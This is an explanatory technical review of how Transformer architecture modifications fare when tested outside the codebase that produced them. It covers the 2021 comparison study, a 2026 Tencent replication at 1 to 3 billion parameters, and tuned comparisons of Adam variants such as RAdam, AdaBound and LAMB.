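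Awkwardly for the study, many of the winning variants came from the same codebase as the test. Fedus and colleagues pointed this out for mixture of experts, the Switch Transformer and the Synthesizer, but classed the gated linear units as minor changes. However, Shazeer, a co-author of the 2021 study, had tried those units in the T5 codebase a year earlier, with the same model size and pretraining task. If they also count as coming from the same codebase, 9 of the 14 variants from that codebase beat the baseline's loss, compared with 6 of the other 37.

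The success of gated linear units in 2021 was closer to a replication than to a transfer. SwiGLU lowered the final loss by 0.041 in Shazeer's experiments (from 1.677 to 1.636) and by 0.049 in the 2021 study. The results also agree on which part of the design matters. Swish and GeLU did not improve the final loss when they replaced ReLU on their own, but both did well inside a gated unit. LiGLU, which multiplies the two linear projections without an activation function, reached a final loss of 1.798 in 2021. The multiplication therefore seems to produce most of the gain.

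There are several possible reasons for a home advantage. People who develop an idea in a codebase drop the versions that fail there, so the ones they publish already suit its defaults. They also know how to implement them well. And several authors of the comparison had invented some of the variants in it, although this did not guarantee a good result. Five of the seven Synthesizer variants failed to beat the baseline. Lan, another co-author, had helped to invent the layer sharing used in a model called ALBERT, and the three variants that shared every layer had the highest final losses in the study, between 2.164 and 2.385. (Sharing is meant to save parameters, and these models had only 20 to 65 million.)

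RMSNorm is better evidence of transfer, since its inventors, Zhang and Sennrich, were not part of the team. Its gain was much smaller than SwiGLU's, but it also increased speed by 5 percent.

Fedus and colleagues recommended that inventors test a new modification in several unrelated codebases and on a wide range of tasks, including some outside language. They also recommended keeping hyperparameters fixed where possible, or at least measuring how sensitive the gain is to them, and reporting the mean and standard deviation of several runs instead of the best one. The study itself used one codebase and one full-length run per variant, so it did not follow the recommendations on codebases and repeated runs.

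So and colleagues followed much of this advice in the same year. They tested Primer in three codebases with default settings, and on small models it reached the original Transformer's quality at least 1.7 times as fast in every comparison. They also adopted RMSNorm and SwiGLU, citing the 2021 results, to make a stronger baseline called Transformer++. At 537 million parameters, Primer was 4.2 times as efficient as the original T5 architecture but only about twice as efficient as Transformer++. Primer transferred well between codebases but lost its lead on the encoder-decoder task.

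### Which winners became standard

Six variants beat the baseline on loss and all four tasks: SwiGLU, GeGLU, ReGLU, RMSNorm, mixture of experts and the Switch Transformer. They represent three ideas, all common in the language models of 2025 and 2026.

SwiGLU is the most common form of gating. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) traces its adoption through Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) calls it standard in modern open-weight models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and the report on Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) both list it. Google's Gemma used GeGLU instead, according to *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports. RMSNorm is so widespread that Raschka often doesn't mark it in his gallery of model architectures.

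Expert layers have also become more widely used, often alongside the other two. Qwen3 came in six versions without experts and two with them. The models in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) combine experts with RMSNorm, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses experts in every feed-forward layer. Untied embeddings, which use separate tables for input and output, also appear in recent designs, including Muse Glimmer and the baselines of *ArchSpace* (2026). In the 2021 study, untied embeddings led by only 0.004 and did worse in the appendix, so the study offers little reason to use them.

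Adoption is encouraging evidence, but laboratories often copy each other's designs without testing each part again, so a part can become standard because it came with a successful model. The Laguna team wrote that after training their first model they revisited many decisions, including some they had made "implicitly rather than deliberately".

Later results on gated units are mixed. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained a GeLU-gated Transformer at five sizes in the same codebase. Its loss was 0.04 lower than the ordinary Transformer's at the base size and 0.05 lower at about 740 million parameters, but at nearly 3 billion both had a loss of 1.49. The gated model still scored higher on SuperGLUE at that size, 82.9 against 81.5. Each size was apparently run only once, so the tie only weakly suggests that the gain shrinks with size. Similarly,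 the Evolved Transformer's loss was slightly lower than the ordinary Transformer's at the smallest size but 0.06 higher at the largest.

So and colleagues found that a 537-million-parameter T5 model with SwiGLU and RMSNorm needed 4,600 hours of chip time to reach the same loss as the original architecture did in 15,700, a speedup of 3.4. They warned that this kind of comparison can exaggerate a gain, because the baseline's loss hardly improves late in a long run at a fixed model size. After a million steps each, the two models' losses differed by only about 0.04.

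Nobody has a settled explanation of why gating helps. Shazeer offered none and attributed its success to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Gating has been adopted anyway, and a newer trick now has to beat a model that already includes it. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2021 comparison with more recent ideas and included SwiGLU in its baseline.

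## Newer Transformer modifications tested at 1 to 3 billion parameters in 2026

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent published a repeat of the 2021 comparison with models five to thirteen times as large. They concluded that most modifications still don't transfer. Their data support a weaker claim, because the statistics are less certain than they look and several of the tested methods differ from the published ones.

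### One recipe for nineteen modifications

The preprint counts 20 modifications, but one of them is the unmodified baseline, a decoder-only Transformer with 1.2 billion parameters and 24 layers. Besides SwiGLU, it includes RMSNorm and rotary positional encoding. Every model trained on 23 billion tokens, about 19 per parameter, with AdamW, a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and sequences of 1,024 tokens. The team did not tune any method separately. (The stated batch size and number of steps multiply to 46 billion tokens, so at least one of the three figures is wrong.)

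Zhao and colleagues ranked the methods by average accuracy on 12 tests instead of by loss. Most are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reading or common sense, but LAMBADA requires the model to supply the last word of a passage. Three baseline runs with different seeds scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent, for a mean of 48.29 and a standard deviation of 0.21 points. QK-Norm and Softpick also had three runs each, and the other modifications had one.

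Most of the modifications alter attention, where the score between two tokens is the dot product of a query vector from one and a key vector from the other. The function that turns the scores x into weights is called softmax:

softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

QK-Norm applies RMSNorm to queries and keys before the dot product, which keeps the scores from growing too large. Softpick sets low weights to exactly zero. Sigmoid attention replaces softmax with a sigmoid applied to each score separately, so the weights need not sum to one. SSMax keeps softmax but multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Selective Attention lets some attention heads (the parallel copies of attention within a layer) hide tokens from others.

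HybridNorm normalizes before the attention part of each block but after the residual addition in the feed-forward part. Sandwich Norm normalizes the input and output of both parts. ReLU² squares the output of ReLU in an ungated feed-forward layer. Hyper-connections carry several parallel vectors per token from layer to layer instead of one. Attention residuals replace the plain sum of earlier layers' outputs with a weighted average with learned weights.

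| Modification | Gain at 1.2 billion (points) | In standard deviations | Gain at 3 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick (altered) | +0.93 | +4.5 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | +3.2 | diverged |
| QK-Norm | +0.53 | +2.5 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | +0.51 | +2.5 | +0.99 |
| ReLU² | +0.49 | +2.4 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | +0.45 | +2.2 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | +0.34 | +1.6 | +1.69 |
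| Gated attention with QK-Norm | +0.26 | +1.2 | not run |
| Selective Attention with QK-Norm | +0.23 | +1.1 | +1.18 |
| Hyper-connections (altered) | −2.03 | −9.8 | diverged |
| Attention residuals | −6.11 | −29.5 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | −6.21 | −29.9 | diverged |
| Sigmoid attention (altered) | −16.12 | −77.7 | −18.03 |

At 1.2 billion parameters, six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six were worse by more than two, and the other seven were within two. After a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests, only Softpick and HybridNorm remained significant improvements.

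### How firm the two successes are

The correction treats the standard deviation of 0.21 as exact, although it comes from only three runs. With so rough an estimate, a single run has to beat the baseline mean by about 5 estimated standard deviations to be significant at the 5 percent level, even before correcting for multiple tests, and none of the modifications did.

Softpick has better evidence. Its other two seeds scored 49.05 and 49.31 percent, so its lead was not due to a lucky first run. A test on three runs of each method gives a p-value of 0.0053, which rises to about 0.10 when multiplied by 19 to correct for multiple comparisons and so misses the usual 0.05 threshold. If the noise is the same for every method, it can be estimated from all nine runs of the baseline, QK-Norm and Softpick, and the corrected value drops to about 0.01. Whether Softpick passes therefore depends on assuming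 equal noise, and three runs per method are too few to check that.

Whatever passed, it was not Softpick as its inventors defined it. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, gave this formula:

Softpick(x)ᵢ = max(0, e^(xᵢ) − 1) / Σⱼ |e^(xⱼ) − 1|

Zhao and colleagues instead computed max(0, softmax(x)ᵢ − 1/n), where n is the number of keys. For four tokens with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. The original Softpick gives 0.68, 0.18, 0.07 and 0, and Zhao and colleagues' formula gives 0.36, 0, 0 and 0. They call their formula the original paper's "rectified softmax" variant, but the variant of that kind in *Softpick* removes negative scores and rescales the rest to sum to one.

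The original Softpick was also meant to solve a different problem. Because softmax weights must sum to one, heads with nothing relevant to read tend to put their attention on the first token, and this goes along with extremely large internal values that make a model hard to compress to low precision. Softpick removed both effects. At 340 million parameters it also matched softmax, with a final loss only 0.004 higher. When its inventors, Zuhri and colleagues, scaled it up to 1.8 billion, its loss was 0.12 higher than softmax's and it scored between 2.5 and 6 points lower on the benchmarks. They suspect that too many heads had stopped producing any output, since 21 percent still produced none at the end of training, compared with 9 percent in the smaller model. The Tencent result is therefore promising evidence for a new variant, but not for the published method.

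HybridNorm's result also stayed significant after the correction, but at 3 billion parameters its training failed with all three seeds, after 3,500, 2,900 and 2,800 steps. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of normalizing after the addition, which lets internal values grow with depth. That is plausible, though the recorded gradients looked normal until shortly before each failure. The failures came soon after the learning rate peaked at step 2,000, and the team acknowledges that a lower peak or a longer warmup might have prevented them. HybridNorm is a poor choice at this size for anyone who can't experiment with those settings.

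### Seven gains at 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues trained 13 configurations at 3 billion parameters, again on about 23 billion tokens. At fewer than 8 tokens per parameter, these models were much less fully trained for their size. HybridNorm, SSMax and the altered hyper-connections diverged, while the baseline, seven candidate improvements and two known failures finished training.

All seven promising modifications that could be trained at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of them, QK-Norm with GeGLU and Selective Attention with QK-Norm, had been indistinguishable from the baseline at the smaller size. Taken at face value, these results contradict the headline finding.

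The 3-billion-parameter baseline had only one seed, however, and all seven gains are measured against it. If that run scored low by chance, all seven are overstated by the same amount. Their average rose from 0.50 points at 1.2 billion parameters to 1.17 at 3 billion. A baseline about 0.7 points too low would explain the increase, but so would tricks that help more in larger models. Assuming the same noise as at the smaller size, the baseline would have to be more than four standard deviations below its true average to erase even the smallest gain, which is very unlikely unless the run was an outlier. Two more baseline runs, each taking about three days on 16 accelerators, would have largely settled the question.

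The ranking of the seven methods is also unreliable. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and the rank correlation between the two model sizes was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven methods.

The study did not prove a benefit for most of the modifications, but it could have missed real ones. The corrected test at 1.2 billion parameters requires a gain of about 0.63 points, so a trick that truly added 0.5 points would pass only about a quarter of the time. A few of the 19 also had little chance of passing. GeGLU replaced SwiGLU, a close relative that did about as well in 2021, and Softmax-Cap limits scores that almost never reach the limit in sequences this short.

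### Low loss with poor accuracy

Zhao and colleagues chose accuracy over loss because the two disagreed sharply for some attention methods.

| Model | Validation loss | Average accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm | 2.477 | 48.8 |
| Softpick (altered) | 2.481 | 49.2 |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3 |
| Sigmoid attention (altered) | 2.547 | 32.2 |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1 |
| Attention residuals | 2.817 | 42.2 |

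Sigmoid attention's loss was only 2.4 percent higher than the baseline's, but its accuracy was 16 points lower. Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference to sigmoid attention spreading its weight too thinly to find one particular earlier word. LAMBADA often requires the model to do this, while most of the tokens that count toward the loss can be predicted from general context. With sigmoid attention, LAMBADA accuracy fell from 42 percent to nearly zero.

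A gap of 2.4 percent is larger than it sounds, though. On the AdamW curve from the first section, the baseline would fall that far behind if it trained on 57 percent of its tokens. This is only a rough guide because the curve comes from different data. Anyone ranking the methods by loss would have rejected sigmoid attention and SSMax, even though the loss understated the damage. The stronger evidence of a mismatch between loss and accuracy is that SSMax and attention residuals had the same accuracy although their losses differed by 0.25.

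Even that evidence may reflect errors in the test. According to Zhao and colleagues, sigmoid attention lost between 3 and 8 points on each of the 11 tasks other than LAMBADA. Even with the collapse on LAMBADA, the average fall would be at most 11 points, not the reported 16. SSMax's reported losses of 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every task are also inconsistent with its average fall of 6.2 points. Sigmoid attention's score of 32.2 percent is about what random guessing would get, judging by the number of answer options in each test, which would be strange for a model with a loss of 2.547.

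The implementation may explain the result. *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) describes sigmoid(x − log n) as the best-practice attention weight, where x is a key's score and n is the sequence length. A typical weight is then small, but a key with a very high score can still get a weight near 1. Zhao and colleagues used sigmoid(x + b)/n, where b is learned and starts at zero. Dividing by n limits every weight to at most 1/n, or about 0.001 in a sequence of 1,024 tokens, however relevant the token is.

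Dividing by n may also have caused trouble at test time. The team measured validation loss on sequences of 1,024 tokens, as in training, but most test questions are much shorter. If the code divided by the actual length, attention outputs on a 100-token question would be ten times as large as any in training. SSMax's formula also contains n. This could explain why these two methods in particular had tolerable validation losses but terrible test scores, though nobody has tested it.

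SSMax also seems to have been scaled incorrectly. Zhao and colleagues multiplied its scores by about 8.3 at the start of training. They compared the inverse of this number, 0.12, with the baseline's scaling factor of 0.125 and concluded that the two matched. But the baseline multiplies its scores by 0.125, so if the code follows the description, SSMax began with attention at least eight times as sharp as the baseline's.

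The advice to measure accuracy as well as loss is still sound, because small differences in loss are unreliable for other reasons. When the team retrained the baseline on different hardware, its loss changed by 0.015, more than the reduction from QK-Norm (0.012) or Softpick (0.008), while its average accuracy stayed within 0.01 points. Single tests are also unreliable, as the same hardware change shifted accuracy on one of the 12 tests by nearly 3 points.

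### Hyper-connections at DeepSeek

Three of the methods that failed or did nothing in the Tencent study have strong reports from other laboratories. For hyper-connections, the conflict probably comes from what the Tencent team left out. The full method keeps n parallel vectors per token, usually four, as the rows of a matrix X, and updates them at each layer F by

X ← R·X + wᵀ·F(r·X)

The row vector r combines the parallel vectors into one input for the layer, w distributes the layer's output among them, and the n-by-n matrix R mixes them with each other. The model learns all three. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek measured the contribution of each. R alone lowered the loss by 0.022, adding r brought the reduction to 0.025, and adding w as well brought it to 0.027.

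Zhao and colleagues tested a version of hyper-connections without the mixing matrices, because modifications in the Tencent codebase had no access to a layer's input. Their version kept the ordinary residual connection and added a slow-moving average of past layer outputs. The mixing matrices produced about four fifths of the gain at DeepSeek, so the failure of this version is not evidence against hyper-connections.

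DeepSeek found that the full method becomes unstable in large models. The matrices R multiply together across dozens of layers, and nothing stops their product from amplifying the signal. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the amplification peaked near 3,000 and the loss jumped around step 12,000. Xie and colleagues solved this by requiring every R to have no negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to one. Such a matrix can only average the parallel vectors, and the same is true of a product of such matrices. The layer approximates this constraint by alternately rescaling rows and columns 20 times, which keeps the amplification below about 1.6.

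The constrained model's final loss was 0.021 lower than the baseline's. It averaged 57.6 over eight benchmarks, compared with 56.7 for unconstrained hyper-connections and 53.1 for the baseline, and took 6.7 percent longer to train. Each figure apparently comes from one run, but DeepSeek did not invent hyper-connections, so the results are evidence that the gain transferred to another laboratory's codebase. The company then used the constrained version in its next flagship series, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes.

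Zhao and colleagues suggest that hyper-connections may need much larger models, and cite their use in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. The claim about V3 appears to be a mistake, since Xie and colleagues list it among models with ordinary residual connections. The results from Xie and colleagues are also evidence against a need for much larger models, because their constrained version of hyper-connections was already ahead at 3 billion parameters and its lead shrank slightly by 27 billion.

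### Attention residuals and gated attention

The disagreement over attention residuals is harder to resolve. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), of the Kimi team, reported in *Attention Residuals* that the gain was consistent across model sizes. They trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and attention residuals improved its results on every task they evaluated. Reading notes on the paper, also titled *Attention Residuals*, report a 1.25x speedup for a lighter version that averages over blocks of layers. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes the improvement in the later Kimi K3 as small but consistent, with about 4 percent more training cost.

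In the Tencent study, the same idea raised the loss by 0.33, roughly the effect of discarding nine tenths of the baseline's training data. Zhao and colleagues say they checked their code line by line against the published equation, but they divided the score of each earlier layer by the square root of the vector length, about 45, and mixed once per layer. The original formula, as restated in *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026), has no such division and mixes separately before each attention and feed-forward part. The division makes the mixing weights about 45 times less sensitive to what the model learns, so the mix may have stayed close to a plain average of the earlier layers for much of training. A failure this large seems more likely to come from an implementation error than from a method that only helps at larger scale, although only a rerun with the original formula could confirm that.

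Adoption by two developers gives attention residuals some further support. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 uses them across 93 layers, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that another developer used the block version in a model with 80 billion parameters.

The results on gated attention may not really conflict. The method multiplies the output of each attention head by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues tested it at Alibaba's Qwen laboratory in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). On a 15-billion-parameter model with expert layers, one gate per head lowered perplexity by 3.9 percent and added only 1.6 million parameters. Adding 201 million parameters in the form of more heads instead lowered it by 1.2 percent. But on an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model, close to the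 size of Tencent's, one gate per head lowered perplexity by only 0.7 percent at the same learning rate. Tencent's gated model also used QK-Norm and scored 0.27 points below the model with QK-Norm alone, a difference well within the noise. In a comparison of single runs, noise could easily hide a gain as small as Qwen's 0.7 percent.

Gating also stabilizes training at high learning rates, a benefit that could not show up under the Tencent recipe. In another set of 1.7-billion-parameter runs, Qiu and colleagues raised the peak learning rate from 0.0053 to 0.008. The ordinary model diverged, while a model with a separate gate for every entry of each head's output improved slightly, from a perplexity of 7.10 to 7.08. The ordinary model's best perplexity was 7.36. Zhao and colleagues trained all their models at 0.0003, a small fraction of either rate. Qwen's much larger batches explain part of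 that difference, but a method that mainly prevents instability can't help much when the learning rate is so low.

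## Adam variants compared under equal tuning budgets

*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2021) listed more than a hundred optimization methods for deep learning, many of them small changes to Adam. Comparing methods under the same training settings is especially unreliable for optimizers, so the main comparisons from 2019 to 2021 tuned every method. These comparisons gave little reason to prefer the newer variants to Adam. Most of the models tested were small even for the time, but later studies have extended the work to language models and to newer optimizers such as Muon, SOAP, Sophia and Lion.

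### Momentum, Adam and four variants

Plain SGD uses only the current gradient g. SGD with momentum keeps a running sum M of past gradients, in which older ones fade, and moves each weight along that sum:

M ← μ · M + g
w ← w − η · M

With the usual μ of 0.9, a constant gradient builds up to ten times its size, while gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel. Nesterov momentum replaces M in the second line with μ · M + g, which gives the newest gradient extra weight.

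Adam uses the same averages m and v as AdamW but has no separate weight-decay term. In full, its update is

m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g
v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²
w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so at step t Adam uses the corrected values m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ). The defaults are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Researchers call Adam and its relatives adaptive methods because they scale each weight's step by the size of that weight's past gradients.

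| Variant | Change to Adam | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AMSGrad | Divides by the largest v so far instead of the current one | Stops the scaling factor from growing again when gradients shrink |
| AdaBound | Keeps each weight's scaled learning rate between two limits that gradually meet | Acts like Adam early in training and like SGD late |
| NAdam | Replaces m with β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g | Adds Nesterov momentum |
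| RAdam | Multiplies early steps by a factor below 1 | Prevents erratic steps at the start |

### Why a fully tuned Adam should not lose to momentum

In 2017 Wilson and others reported that carefully tuned SGD could beat adaptive methods on several datasets, and questioned the value of those methods. Choi, Shallue and colleagues replied in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) that such results depend on which hyperparameters the researchers tune. With the right settings, Adam can behave almost exactly like SGD with momentum, so with enough tuning it should do at least as well.

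To see this, make ε so large that √v̂ is negligible beside it. Adam then divides every weight's step by nearly the same number, ε, and is no longer adaptive. After the early steps m̂ is almost equal to m. If β₁ equals μ, then m contains the same fading sum of gradients as M, multiplied by 1 − μ. With a learning rate of η_A, Adam's update becomes

w ← w − η_A · (1 − μ) / ε · M

This matches a momentum step with learning rate η_S if

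η_A = η_S · ε / (1 − μ)

For example, to match momentum SGD with η_S = 0.1 and μ = 0.9, Adam with ε = 1,000 needs η_A = 1,000 under the formula. If no gradient entry exceeds 1 in magnitude, √v̂ is at most 1, so ignoring it changes each step by no more than 0.1 percent. The bias correction to m̂ makes Adam's first step ten times too large, but this effect fades within about 50 steps, and a suitable learning-rate schedule can remove it.

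Adam can imitate SGD with momentum if ε is large and the learning rate is raised in proportion. That can require a learning rate of 1,000, which few people would try because the usual value for Adam is about 0.001. A search that leaves ε at 10⁻⁸ can't find these settings, so Adam can lose a comparison that it would have tied with a wider search. Similar relationships hold between other pairs of optimizers. Momentum with μ = 0 is plain SGD, and NAdam with a large ε imitates Nesterov momentum.

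In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the more general optimizer never performed worse than its special case once they had tuned both thoroughly. They could also contradict published rankings by changing the search space (the hyperparameters tuned and the range of values tried). They concluded that the search space may be the single most important explanation for the rankings in recent papers.

The argument also implies that some wins over Adam are less impressive than they look. Suppose someone adds a useless feature to Adam, with a hyperparameter that can turn it off. With unlimited tuning, the new optimizer will do at least as well as Adam, and noise between runs will sometimes make it look better.

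### How rankings depend on the number of trials

Most users can run only a few tuning trials. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020, often cited as Sivaprasad et al.) argued in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* that a fair comparison must account for the effort of finding good settings. They defined an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution for each hyperparameter. For every optimizer and task, they trained many models with settings sampled from these distributions. They could then simulate a search with a budget of 16 trials, for example, by drawing 16 of the models at random and keeping the best. Averaging the results of many such draws gives the expected result at that budget.

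The team used nine tasks, including image classification, predicting the next character in *War and Peace* and judging whether film reviews were positive. They tested Adam with only the learning rate tuned, and again with β₁, β₂ and ε tuned as well. On the classification tasks, tuning only the learning rate did better on average with budgets of up to 16 trials. With larger budgets, tuning all four settings overtook it on three datasets, but its unlucky searches still ended with much worse results.

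Fully tuned Adam can in principle do at least as well as Adam with default settings, because it can use those settings too, but random search needs many trials to realize that advantage. Teja S and colleagues drew ε from between 10⁻⁸ and 1, with every power of ten equally likely, so only one trial in eight had an ε above 0.1. Adam could imitate momentum in such a trial only if the learning rate also matched ε.

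Averaged over the nine tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned led several versions of SGD, which were about 20 percent behind it at the smallest budgets and about 10 percent behind at the largest. Fully tuned Adam came within 2 or 3 percent of it. The best choice varied by task, and with a large enough budget SGD became the better option on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and on *War and Peace*.

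These results depend partly on the search distributions, which the team chose with a separate random search on most of the same tasks. They did not count that search toward the tuning budget. The ranges might be less suitable for a new kind of problem, so tuning could take more trials, and the increase could be larger for some optimizers than for others.

### Fifteen optimizers on eight problems

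Schmidt and colleagues ran a much larger comparison and, unlike most people who publish optimizer results, were not promoting their own method. They chose the 15 optimizers that seemed most popular. The methods they left out made up less than 4 percent of the optimizer mentions they counted in paper titles and abstracts from 2020. The 15 included SGD, both kinds of momentum, Adam, the four variants in the table above, and RMSProp, an older adaptive method.

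| Part of the design | Options |
|---|---|
| Optimizers | 15 |
| Problems | Four image classifiers, two image generators, one character-prediction model and one artificial function |
| Tuning budgets | 1 run with default settings, or 25, 50 or 75 runs with random settings |
| Learning-rate schedules | Constant; cosine decay; cosine decay with restarts; a rise, a plateau and a fall |

The comparison covered 1,920 configurations. The team based the search ranges on advice from an optimizer's inventors when it was available, and otherwise used similar ranges for similar hyperparameters. For the largest budget, they drew the last 25 settings from narrower ranges that contained the best fifth of the first 50. They tuned with one seed, then repeated the winning setting with ten seeds and recorded the final result on test data. They trained 53,760 models in total, or 112 for each combination of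 optimizer, problem and schedule.

No optimizer won on all eight problems. Nesterov momentum often beat Adam at image classification, and RMSProp was consistently best at predicting characters in *War and Peace*. Some methods that did well elsewhere did badly on the image generators. The rankings also changed with the tuning budget and the schedule. Adam remained competitive, and none of the newer methods beat it significantly and consistently.

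Nesterov momentum's wins are compatible with Choi and colleagues' argument, because Schmidt and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate, β₁ and β₂ but not ε. They acknowledged that Adam with a tunable ε can approximate SGD, and treated it as a separate optimizer that is more powerful but harder to tune.

Tuning usually helped, but only modestly. With a constant learning rate, 50 tuning runs gave a median improvement of 3.4 percent over the default settings. With 75 runs and a learning rate that rose, leveled off and then fell, the median improvement was 5.2 percent. Results varied widely, and tuning sometimes made performance worse.

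The study also found that switching optimizers changed results about as much as changing one optimizer's hyperparameters or random seed. A new variant could therefore easily have beaten Adam in a paper that tested it on only one or two of these problems. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that "there are now enough optimizers" and urged researchers to look for substantially different methods.

### Why several default settings can replace tuning

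The same study found that running several optimizers with their default settings and keeping the best worked about as well as spending the same compute on tuning one optimizer. Keeping the better of just two, untuned Adam and untuned AdaBound, generally worked about as well as the tuned methods, except on the two image generators.

This is less surprising if different optimizers' scores are distributed much like one optimizer's scores under different settings. Either approach then draws several scores from similar distributions and keeps the highest. If the scores were normal and independent, the best of 15 would average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 25 would average 1.97. Default settings also benefit from their inventors' tuning, while a random search can waste trials on settings that hardly work.

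Schmidt and colleagues suggested a further reason. An adaptive method changes its step size during training, so it has something like a built-in learning-rate schedule. Trying another optimizer may therefore have much the same effect as trying another schedule.

The choice of optimizer still matters. Adam, NAdam, RAdam and AdaBound did well with their default settings on several problems, while SGD, both kinds of momentum and AMSGrad often did badly without tuning. The team also warned that relying on defaults might not work for Transformers, which they had not tested.

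### RAdam and learning-rate warmup

RAdam is a good example of a variant whose benefit has a simpler explanation. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond*, proposed it to explain and replace learning-rate warmup. In the first few steps, v̂ is an average of very few squared gradients, so the factor 1/√v̂ is unreliable. Under the assumptions of their analysis, its variance is infinite at first. RAdam multiplies Adam's step by a correction ω:

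ρ∞ = 2 / (1 − β₂) − 1
ρ = ρ∞ − 2t · β₂ᵗ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
ω = √[ (ρ − 4)(ρ − 2) ρ∞ / ((ρ∞ − 4)(ρ∞ − 2) ρ) ]

Ma and Yarats (2019), in *On the Adequacy of Untuned Warmup for Adaptive Optimization*, pointed out that RAdam's rectification term ω depends only on β₂ and the step number t. RAdam takes four steps of SGD with momentum, to which ω does not apply, and then runs ordinary Adam with a fixed warmup schedule. Replacing or skipping those four steps made no practical difference.

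"On the Adequacy of Untuned Warmup for Adam" recommends a simpler schedule than RAdam's, raising the learning rate linearly over 2/(1 − β₂) steps, or 2,000 steps for the default β₂ of 0.999. The table shows the fraction of the full learning rate that each schedule gives.

| Step | RAdam | Linear warmup |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

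RAdam rises faster at first and then more slowly, but the total reduction over the whole of training is nearly the same.

Ma and Yarats also disputed the theory. At the first step, m̂ is the gradient g and √v̂ is its absolute value, so (ignoring ε) Adam moves every weight by exactly η, even though the variance of 1/√v̂ is supposedly infinite. They argued that Adam needs warmup because its early steps are too large. In a simulation where the gradients were pure noise, the typical step fell from η to about 0.16η after 40 steps because the gradients averaged in m began to cancel.

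One paper compared linear warmup with RAdam by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine combinations of learning rate and β₂, using five seeds for each. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the default β₂, the average error was 28.3 percent for linear warmup and 28.4 percent for RAdam. The paper described the methods as indistinguishable in every setting, which is slightly too strong, because at a learning rate of 0.01 with the same β₂, RAdam's error was 29.8 percent, compared with 28.7 percent for linear warmup. There was also little difference between the methods when training a Transformer language model.

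In the original paper, Liu and colleagues said RAdam's main benefit over Adam with warmup was easier tuning, and they did not claim much higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they reported 91.38 percent for RAdam and 91.29 for Adam with warmup, a gap smaller than the seed noise Picard later measured for another network on the same dataset. At a high learning rate, Adam with 100 warmup steps fell to 90.13 percent, while RAdam reached 91.06. A longer warmup might have closed that gap, but users would have had to find the right length.

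Later results support the simpler explanation but also show the limits of any fixed warmup. *Ranger21* (2021) replaced the RAdam used in an earlier version of its optimizer with linear warmup, which behaved similarly and was much simpler. In *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024), RAdam with weight decay beat AdamW without warmup but couldn't match AdamW with a longer warmup. At the β₂ used there, RAdam's built-in warmup lasts about 40 steps, and even 100 steps were too few. Ma and Yarats's rule also gives 40 steps, so it would probably have been too short as well.

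### Large batches without LARS or LAMB

LARS and LAMB address a different problem, which arises when training with very large batches. Engineers can shorten training by spreading such a batch across many processors, but they then have fewer steps to reach the same result. Each step must therefore make more progress, and a learning rate large enough for one layer may be too large for another.

Both methods set the length of each layer's step in proportion to the size of its weights. If W is the list of weights in one layer and ‖·‖ is the length of a list treated as a vector, the updates are

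LARS: W ← W − η · (‖W‖ / ‖M‖) · M
LAMB: W ← W − η · (‖W‖ / ‖u‖) · u, where u = m / √v

LARS thus rescales a momentum step and LAMB an Adam step. In both cases, a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights of every layer by 1 percent of their overall length. (These formulas leave out weight decay and the small corrections.)

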